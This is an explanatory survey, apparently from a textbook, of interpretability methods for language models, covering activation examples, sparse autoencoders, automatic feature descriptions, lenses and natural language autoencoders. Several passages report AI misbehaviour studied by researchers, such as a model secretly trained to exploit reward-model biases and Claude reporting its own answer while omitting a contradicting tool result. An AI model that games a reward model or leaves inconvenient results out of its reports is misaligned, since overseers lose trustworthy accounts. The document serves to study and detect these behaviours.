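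The middle of the range usually contains many more passages than the top. Suppose 300 passages have activations around 9 and 30,000 have activations around 4.5. The top group contributes 300 × 9 = 2,700 to the unit's total activation and the middle group contributes 135,000, or 98% of the two together. A description that fits only the top group leaves out most of the unit's activity. The top examples are still worth looking at, because activations in the middle may partly be noise and a strong activation affects the output more than a weak one.

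### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the top examples can also depend on the corpus. They used BERT-base, which has a running vector of 768 numbers for each token. They represented each sentence by the final vector of CLS, a special token that BERT adds to every input, and treated each position in that vector as a neuron.

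The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the same model followed a different pattern in each of three datasets, and any one of these patterns would have looked convincing alone. In questions from Quora, the sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In Wikipedia passages, they started with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

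To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a random sample of Wikipedia and the novels. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and recorded any property that several of the sentences shared. Each set was either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted combination of all 768 neurons), or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

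| Type of set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

So the patterns in the top examples were not just imagined. But they rarely carried over from one dataset to another, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions also did as well as neurons, whereas neurons would be expected to do better if they had special meanings of their own.

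Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, the datasets occupy such different regions of BERT's activation space that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector. The top examples in each dataset therefore come from different regions. Second, sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common, whether or not the direction means anything. Third, annotators made errors. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

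Unusual sentences made up a large part of the lists. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others accounted for 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared 56 times. But these sentences don't fully explain the illusion, which remained when the researchers left out the most distant 1% or 10%.

The study is small, with five to eight neuron sets from each dataset. Its "neurons" are positions in the running vector, and there was little reason to expect these to be more meaningful than random directions. Units in the wide MLP layer might do better. The results for one vector per sentence may also not apply to separate activations for each token, which Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest for further work. But the first two causes don't depend on these details, because any model that gives similar texts similar vectors could produce coherent-looking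 lists of top examples for a meaningless direction.

### Looking beyond the top

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. When they compared a neuron's top ten activations in two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top-ten sentence from one dataset had a higher activation than every top-ten sentence from the other. A single top-ten list from the combined data would then contain only the first dataset's examples and miss the meaning suggested by the second. Making a separate list for each dataset avoids this.

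*NeuronScope* (2026) combines a corpus of chatbot conversations with one of web text to study neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. It counts how many distinct meanings each neuron has, rather than looking for a single description, and scores descriptions by how well they predict the neuron's activations. The method can find several meanings per neuron, but only those that appear among the high activations in the combined corpus.

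A second remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. They sorted the sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from the lowest group to the highest. By chance, this should happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs in each dataset, and for 1.9% in all four datasets at once, where chance would give almost none. So some directions in BERT have a consistent meaning, although lists of ten sentences are a poor way to find them.

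Units in image networks have many more meanings in the middle of their activation range than at the top. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) cites an earlier finding that 31% of units responded to unrelated concepts at their highest activations. In the paper's own check of 128 units across all activation ranges, the figure was about 85%. The paper also reports ranges with labels such as "black or blue or grey", where the unit probably wasn't recognising anything in particular, so a different label in the middle of the range is not always a second meaning.

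Changing activations can help show whether a model relies on them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) argues that different concepts occupy different ranges of the same neuron's activations in language models. In one of its tests, masking only the ranges associated with a class reduced accuracy on that class by 79 to 93 percentage points, while the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by at most 1.5 points. The model evidently relied on the activations in those ranges.

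The third remedy is to include counterexamples, passages that fit the description but don't activate the unit, like the sleeping prisoner above. They are needed to rule out descriptions that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that asking people whether a description fits the most activating inputs measures only *recall*, the share of those inputs that the description covers. "English text" would get a perfect score for every unit when the corpus is in English, however many top examples people checked.

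Checking a description against all inputs takes a lot of work, and a random sample would contain few interesting cases because most units are inactive on most text. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) use importance sampling, which picks informative inputs more often and gives them less weight in the average to compensate. This cut the cost of human ratings by a factor of about 30 compared with uniform sampling. They tested it on two vision models, but the basic idea doesn't depend on images.

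### Testing labels on new sentences

Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, apply some of these ideas to a text classifier. They trained an LSTM to sort news stories into world, sports, business, and science and technology, and it reached 90% accuracy. They then studied the 64 units of its last hidden layer on 7,600 test stories.

For each unit, a program compared the stories that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation with those that produced at most 20%. It picked out words characteristic of the first group but not common in the second, and matched them to nouns in the dictionary database WordNet. These nouns became the unit's label. Eleven units were never active or had no usable nouns, which left 53.

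For each unit, Das and colleagues then had GPT-4 write 20 new sentences that contained the concepts in the unit's label and 20 that did not. They used half of these for a first test and half for a second. A label passed if at least 80% of the sentences with the concepts raised the unit's activation above 80% of its maximum. In the first test 31 labels passed, and 25 of those also passed the second. For 23 of the 25, activation differed by a statistically significant amount between the two kinds of sentence.

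This is a stricter test than reading a list of examples, because a label has to predict activations on sentences that weren't used to choose it. But many of the labels are nearly the same. Seven of the 25 units are labelled with some combination of Iraq, Baghdad and the Gaza Strip, and most of the others have labels about sport, software or companies. These correspond closely to the four classes, as one might expect in the last layer before the answer. A unit labelled "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad" may respond to world news in general, if many of the world stories in the collection are about the Middle East. A sentence about an election in Brazil could distinguish the two, but the test didn't require any such sentences. The labels also leave out every story between 20% and 80% of a unit's maximum, the range that contained the referee, bank and landlord examples.

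## Summaries of learned features in language models

Better samples and stricter tests can improve the description of a unit, but they help little when the unit responds to unrelated things. In a small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No short label fits all of these, so many researchers now display directions instead of units.

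An alternative would be to train networks whose units each have one meaning. Bricken and colleagues tried this by making very few units active at a time, but the units still had mixed meanings. They explain why with a network that has one on-off neuron and predicts the next token in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct token. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the network is always right in A and guesses between three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and its average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours a neuron that switches on for both situations.

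### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues therefore left the language model as it was and used a second network to find directions in its activations. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a middle layer. In a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, the middle layer usually has many more units than the input has numbers, but only a few of them are active at once. The input is an activation vector x, such as the activations of one MLP layer at one token. The encoder calculates

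f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

and the decoder uses the results to rebuild the vector:

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Each i is a *latent*. Its direction d_i is a vector of length 1, and f_i(x) is its activation. The weights w_i and the constants b and c_i come from training, which minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed vector. The second, called the L1 penalty, increases with the total activation of the latents, and λ sets its weight.

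Suppose a layer has only two units, whose activations can be negative, and an SAE has found three latents in it:

| Latent | Direction |
|---|---|
| Law | (1, 0) |
| Sport | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Cookery | (−0.5, −0.87) |

In this simplified example, the encoder uses these directions as its weights, and b and c_i are zero. For the activation vector (−1, 1.73), the law latent gives −1, which the max turns into 0. Sport gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, and cookery gives 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which also becomes 0. The decoder then multiplies the sport direction by 2 and recovers the original vector, apart from rounding. The display can show "sport, 2" instead of two numbers that mean little on their own.

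The penalty is necessary because other combinations produce the same vector. The three directions add up to zero, so law 1, sport 3 and cookery 1 would also give (−1, 1.73). The activations in that combination total 5 instead of 2, so with λ = 0.1 its penalty is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for "sport, 2". The penalty also makes activations slightly too low. An activation of 1.95 would have a penalty of 0.195 and an error of 0.0025, and their total of 0.1975 is slightly less than the 0.2 for the correct answer. Some newer SAEs instead use a rule called TopK, which keeps the k strongest latents and sets the others to zero.

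A text about both law and sport is harder to reconstruct. If each is present with strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87). The encoder gives both latents an activation of 0.5, so the rebuilt vector is only half as long as it should be. The error occurs because the two directions are not at right angles. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, many directions can be almost at right angles to each other, so mixtures are rebuilt much more accurately as long as few latents are active together.

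Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors from a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. Most of the paper concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents. To test how much it captured, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the increase in the model's prediction loss. The increase was 21% of that caused by setting the whole layer to zero. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, it was 5.5%. They warn against using these figures to judge how much of the layer people understand, because some latents have no clear meaning and explaining the remaining loss may take more and more latents.

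### What a feature page shows

A feature page collects information about a single latent. The website Neuronpedia hosts these pages for open models such as Gemma 2. "Towards Monosemanticity" (Bricken et al., 2023) came with an early set, including a page for a latent that responds to Arabic script. That latent is a good example to examine because a program can check whether a character is Arabic.

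The histogram shows how often the latent activates at each level. Bricken and colleagues coloured its bars by whether the token was Arabic. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5, so strong activations almost always occur on Arabic and the weakest mostly on other tokens. Readers can see this only because the bars are coloured. No simple program could sort the tokens for a latent about fantasy games, so a plain histogram would show only how rarely that latent is active and how its activations are distributed.

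The bars also leave out tokens on which the latent should have been active but wasn't. In some Arabic passages, it was inactive on the prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different Arabic latent was active instead. Over 40 million tokens, its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's measure of Arabic script. Several latents together would detect Arabic text better.

The coloured examples that fill much of the page come from several ranges of activation, which avoids the main problem with lists of top examples. To compare latents with neurons, one of the paper's authors rated 412 ranges from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't suggest any meaning and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Higher ranges also fitted the proposed meaning better than lower ones. The gap between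 latents and neurons is large, but it rests on one person's judgement. The examples also come from a single collection of text, so a latent could still look different in another collection, as the BERT neurons did.

Next to the examples is a list of output tokens that the latent makes more likely. A language model ends by multiplying its running vector by an *unembedding matrix*, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a *logit*. In a model with one layer, a program can follow the latent's direction straight through to these scores:

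effect on logits ≈ d_i W_out W_U

where W_out contains the weights that take the MLP's activations back to the running vector. For the Arabic latent, most tokens have an effect near zero, and a small separate group with high values consists mainly of Arabic characters and pieces of them. The SAE had no access to these later weights during training, so the match is useful evidence that the latent has a role in the model.

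The list can still exaggerate that role. The latent's activations may be too weak to matter, or it may be active only where something else has already made those tokens very unlikely. In a deeper model, later layers can also change the effect. Bricken and colleagues therefore set the latent to zero and ran the rest of the model again. The page underlines each token according to whether its probability fell or rose. Without the latent, Arabic tokens became less likely and some punctuation became slightly more likely. The researchers also held latents at a high value while the model generated text, and the text matched the latents' meanings.

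Most people first read the written description at the top of a page. A model usually writes this description, which summarises the other parts of the page and so can be wrong in all the same ways.

### Automatic descriptions and their scores

An SAE may have millions of latents, far too many for people to describe. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual solution, a three-step method that it applied to neurons.

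1. **Describe.** Show a language model passages in which the unit is active, with the activation of each token, and ask for a short description.
2. **Predict.** Give a model the description and some other passages without their activations. Have it predict the activation of each token.
3. **Score.** Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

A description can score above 0.8 without covering everything a unit responds to. For example, the invented court unit from the previous section has real activations of 9.4 on "sentenced", 4.9 on "disallowed" (about a goal), and 0 on two other tokens. Given the description "court decisions", the model predicts 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation between the real and predicted activations is 0.86, although the description leaves out referees' decisions.

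Even so, few of GPT-2 XL's neurons reached 0.8. OpenAI says most of these weren't very interesting, and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanations improved the scores. But the method only covers what activates a neuron, not its effects. A neuron that is active on full stops could make the model capitalise the next word, or could count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons were active on all and only the texts that fitted their explanations, and whether changing a neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and there was little or no evidence that the neurons had the effects their explanations implied.

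Descriptions of latents are more predictive than descriptions of neurons. Bricken and colleagues had the language model Claude predict from a description of a latent or neuron whether it promotes a given token. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The most detailed comparison of scoring methods is by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They argue that a description should mainly separate passages that activate a latent from those that don't, since a latent is inactive nearly all the time. Predicting an exact activation for every token is expensive and adds little. They proposed several cheaper scores and compared them with human ratings of 81 descriptions:

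| Method | Task | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation of every token | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the right tokens are marked | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | Say whether a passage activates the latent | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | Measure how similar the description and the passage are | 0.32 | $50 |

The costs are estimates, and those for the first three methods use the open model Llama 70B as the scorer. The scores can differ in informative ways. For example, a description that names the right word but not the right context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Detection also includes passages that don't activate the latent, so a description such as "English text" no longer gets full marks.

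The descriptions in the paper's examples vary in quality. "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another latent's description, which begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", scored 0.68 and 0.56, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. This second description reads as normal English but covers a large share of all nouns, so a page that printed it without its scores would be misleading.

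The examples used in the first step affect the descriptions. When Paulo and colleagues showed the model only top-activating examples, it wrote short, specific descriptions that often failed on weaker activations. When they took examples from the whole range of activations, the descriptions covered more cases but were sometimes too vague. Neither choice is best for every latent. Researchers often score descriptions only on top-activating examples, which cannot reveal failures on weaker activations.

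Some latents are easier to describe by what they do. Paulo and colleagues found one in the open model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, but no simple description fits the texts that activate it. Its detection score was only 0.6. For latents like this, they strengthened the latent while the model wrote and calculated

S = average log p(description | altered text) − average log p(description | normal text)

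where p is the probability that a scoring model gives to the description after reading the text. The score is high if the altered text makes the description easier to guess. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure. A poor score on the usual tests may therefore mean that the page describes the wrong end of the latent, rather than that the latent is meaningless.

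The method is now cheap enough for small projects. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), describing 540 latents cost about $5 and scoring them about $45.

### Does the model use these latents?

A latent can have a good description and still be an artefact of the autoencoder rather than a feature the model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) mentions the dream of listing all of a model's features to guarantee that it won't do dangerous things such as deceiving people. That would only work if the latents were the features the model uses and none were missing.

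Bricken and colleagues found some evidence that the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reflect features the language model itself uses. They trained a second language model on the same data from a different random starting point, and trained an SAE on its activations. This SAE also had a latent for Arabic script, and its activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic latent in the first SAE. A latent for Hebrew in the first SAE had a similar match in the second. The latents' effects on the model's output also support this view, because there would be no obvious reason for an SAE that merely sorted the training data into groups to find directions that promote the right tokens. When they trained an SAE on a version of the network with shuffled weights, they could not interpret most of its latents, except for those that responded to a single token.

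In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same language model and data, with only the random starting weights changed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents, or learned features, on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent than those using TopK. Paulo and Belrose conclude that latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and not a complete list of what the model uses.

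The features an SAE finds also depend on its size. Bricken and colleagues' SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of their larger SAEs had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts. They suspect that there is an ideal set of very specific features, and that a small SAE merges similar ones. But nobody has found a good reason for latents to stop splitting into more specific ones at any particular size, so the number of latents on a list is weak evidence of how many features the model has.

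Two SAEs can also learn different directions that span the same space. Suppose one SAE has latents in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has latents in the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first represents the vector (3, 4) using two latents with activations of 3 and 4, while the second uses a single latent with an activation of 5. Both reconstruct the vector exactly, but a reader would see two concepts in the first SAE's display and one in the second's.

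Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that this explains at least part of the disagreement. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a separately trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but together they reflected the same small subspaces in each training run.

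This seems the most convincing account so far, because it explains how the Arabic latent can reappear in a different model while most latents in a large SAE don't. It also suggests a simple improvement to feature pages, which is to show how often a similar latent appears in other SAEs. Readers could then judge whether to take this particular direction seriously or to look at the group it belongs to.

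### Attribution graphs

A feature page describes one latent over many texts. An *attribution graph* shows many latents on one text, with arrows for their estimated effects on each other and on the output. A simple estimate of the effect of a latent on an output y uses the gradient:

effect ≈ f_i × ∂y/∂f_i

For example, a graph of the loan network can use its two units in place of latents. In one version of the network, the score is s = 0.5h − g. For the applicant with h = 4 and g = 1, the arrow from h to the score has a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the arrow from g has a value of −1, which add up to the score of 1. In the other version, where s = −g, the arrow from h has a value of zero. The graph therefore shows each unit's effect on the score, which a picture of the activations leaves out. The sum is exact here because the last step is linear. In a deep network, the gradient can change as soon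 as an activation changes, so the arrows are only estimates.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used an attribution graph to study a strange answer from Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. In the graph, a latent for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and it contributed more to the answer than a latent for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's output. Colouring the text by activation would have shown that both latents were active, but not which had more influence on the answer.

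The graph explains only this one answer. Its labels are the automatic descriptions from the feature pages, including their mistakes. It can't show anything the SAE failed to capture. To confirm an arrow, a researcher still has to change the latent and see what happens.

### Reading a layer as a list of words

Displays of a layer don't have to use latents. The *logit lens* takes the running vector h_ℓ from a middle layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

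lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The display lists the most probable tokens, often in a grid with a column for each token of the text and a row for each layer. The method needs no training and works on any model with an unembedding matrix.

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents words in the same way as the last layer. Suppose the last layer represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1). If a middle layer stores "cat" as (0, 1), and later layers swap the two numbers, the logit lens will output "dog" for that middle layer. The assumption works fairly well in late layers, because each layer only adds something to the running vector. In early layers, the lists of words it produces are often meaningless.

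A variant called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This can produce a different distortion, because if the final answer is predictable from an early layer, the correction may learn to show that answer before the model has computed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" and miss the intermediate steps.

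That paper introduces another correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the running vector affects the final vectors at the same token and all later ones, and averages this over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

The display shows softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)). If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the two-animal example, J_ℓ would be the matrix that swaps the two numbers, and the display would correctly show "cat". Because the average includes later tokens, the list contains words that the vector makes the model more likely to use at some point, not just as the next word.

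In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it showed the rest of "crookedly". None of the arithmetic appeared in the output.

The directions for the listed words can also affect the model's output. When the model was about to report which sport it had picked, the lens showed "Soccer". The researchers replaced the part of the vector in the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount in the "Rugby" direction, and the model answered "Rugby". They then tested whether these directions matter more for such reports than other directions that represent the same concept. They split the vectors for various concepts into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part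 contained only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

The paper compares these directions to a "global workspace", an idea from neuroscience about how the brain makes some information widely available. According to Anthropic, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts without these directions, but it lost more complex abilities. Readers can use the display without the comparison, and the researchers say that several parts of the theory have no clear equivalent in a language model.

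The list is a very incomplete summary of a layer. A small number of lens directions can express at most 10% of an activation's variance. The lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. The list may even omit a concept that the model is clearly using. When the researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, it correctly continued with one, but "adjective" appeared on the list only when they asked about the part of speech. A word's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the information.

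Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example on an open model. This is a useful start, but it isn't an independent test of the larger claims.

### Turning an activation into a sentence

Latents and lenses can only express an activation as a list of items from a fixed set. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, to produce ordinary text instead. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation vector h in place of a token and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector, giving R(z). Training minimises

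L = average of |h − R(z)|²

and the paper measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation vector. Always answering with h̄ would give an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. The NLAs in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The formula doesn't reward descriptions for being readable or true. In some early experiments the text became garbled while the FVE continued to rise. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about". This keeps the text readable, but some of the wording may come from Claude's guesses about how models work. The descriptions don't seem to contain a hidden code, since paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them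 into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

Descriptions of this kind helped researchers trace a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began its answer, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

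They also tested whether the descriptions are connected to the model's behaviour. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and made related changes, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to Claude's activation. Claude then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This supports the main idea of the description, but doesn't show that every statement in it was true.

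Many of the NLA's statements are false. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were correct more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Removing a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. All of these checks concern statements about the text, which can be compared with the original, whereas statements about what the model is planning or suspects are more interesting but much harder to verify.

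Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal causes the problem. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify it, and a description can provide this while being wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. The French translations make a purely arbitrary code unlikely, but they don't show that the descriptions are true, since a false description is still false when translated.

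The verbaliser may also work out what the original text said and then comment on the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalisers on twelve models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalisers hadn't seen these versions of the models, but they named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They were therefore doing more than copying the text, though they could still have guessed the word from the hints.

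A verbaliser may also use its own knowledge instead of information in the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found signs of this in earlier systems, which may work only if the verbaliser was trained on the same kind of data as the model it describes. The same problem affects the most impressive test of NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (a model that scores answers during training). AI agents with access to an NLA could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so it had learned about those biases too. The result shows that NLAs can help find hidden knowledge, but it doesn't show that the verbaliser got that knowledge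 from the activation.

An NLA also takes a lot of compute to run, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. They mostly use NLAs to find possible explanations, which they then check in other ways. With the rigged code tool, the idea that Claude had worked out 491 in advance came from the NLA, and they tested it with the attribution graph.

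## Constructing a text that excites a unit

A list of top-activating examples can only contain text that somebody has already written. If a unit responds most strongly to a rare misspelling or an odd combination of words, the corpus may not include one. With image classifiers, researchers avoid this limit by constructing an artificial picture through gradient ascent. The equivalent for a language model is to find

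t* = argmax_t f(t)

where t is a sequence of n tokens and f(t) is the activation of a unit, latent or direction when the model reads it.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁶ sequences of 12 tokens, so a program can't try them all. It can't use plain gradient ascent either, because there are no intermediate steps between words.

In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) first tried adjusting the tokens' vectors instead. The optimised vectors had an average cosine of only 0.24 with the vector of the nearest real word (1 means the same direction). Replacing each vector with its nearest word produced texts that activated the units less than texts found by an ordinary corpus search.

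### Blending words

One solution is to limit the search to mixtures of real words. A model finds a word's vector by multiplying a list x by a matrix that has one row for each word in the vocabulary. Normally x has a 1 for the chosen word and a 0 for every other word. If x can contain fractions, such as 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the result is a blend of the two vectors, and gradient ascent can adjust the fractions. But the search may settle on a blend that doesn't correspond to any word.

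The *Gumbel-softmax* method gradually forces the blend towards a single word. Eric Jang, Shixiang Gu and Ben Poole described it in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). If π_v is the current fraction of word v, the method uses

p = softmax((log π + g) / τ), with g_v = −log(−log u_v)

where each u_v is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is called the temperature. Without the noise g, three words with fractions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would have these weights:

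| Temperature τ | "cat" | "dog" | "chair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The search starts at a high temperature, where many words contribute, and lowers it until one word has nearly all the weight. The noise makes "dog" come out on top in 30% of draws, so the search keeps trying words other than the leading one. Choosing the top word at every step would also produce real text, but a small change in the fractions usually doesn't change which word is on top, so the search would have no gradient to follow. The softmax does have a gradient, but *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) says one can only "hope" that the result approximates a real choice.

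Poerner and colleagues tested the method on Imaginet, a small recurrent network that they trained on 566,435 image captions. One half of the network predicts the next word and the other predicts visual features of the scene. On 160 randomly chosen units, Gumbel-softmax generally found texts with higher activations than a search of the captions did. Three of their examples are:

| Unit | Best text from the captions | Activation | Optimised text | Activation |
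|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual half, unit 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.4 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.5 |
| Language half, predicts "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.3 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.5 |
| Language half, predicts "left" | a giraffe looks to its | 10.6 | fest stares stares to their | 13.2 |

The optimised texts are ugly, but they help show whether a unit responds to words such as "a" and "and". A list of top captions can't show this, because most captions are grammatical and contain such words anyway. The optimised texts for the visual half rarely included them. Those for the language half sometimes included them just before the predicted word, as in "under an" before "umbrella". Poerner and colleagues conclude that the visual half responds to content words and that the language half has learned some syntax.

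### Why the method failed on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied the same method to BERT but made the search easier by starting from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the unit. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570. But the results were unpredictable, and searches often ended with a lower activation than they started with. Changing a single word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but not always.

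With only one word to change, they could check the search's result by trying every word in the vocabulary. In one sentence, "hands" activated the unit most, but the search had given it a very low weight in the blend while the temperature was still fairly high. As the temperature fell, the search ruled out more and more words and couldn't return to "hands". It was left with the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the unit strongly.

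For example, suppose each token's vector is a single number, 1 for token A, 5 for token B and 9 for token C. The unit's activation is zero for A and B and 4 for C, so C is the best token. But the activation is 10 at 3, which is an equal blend of A and B, so the search shifts weight from C to A and B. When the temperature falls, the weight concentrates on either A or B, and both give zero.

Bäuerle and Wexler found a second problem when they examined a unit that was highly active on the word "for". Words with similar vectors barely activated the unit, so a search that moved gradually through the vector space would have had little to guide it towards "for".

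The method worked better with more information about the target. In this version, the target was an entire layer's activations for one sentence, and the search started from a random sentence of the same length. For early layers, this recovered much of the original sentence. For some later layers, it replaced words with related ones, such as "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues". These substitutions suggest which differences between words matter less in a given layer. But the original goal was to find a text for a single unit, which provides only one number to match instead of hundreds.

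### Optimising without real words

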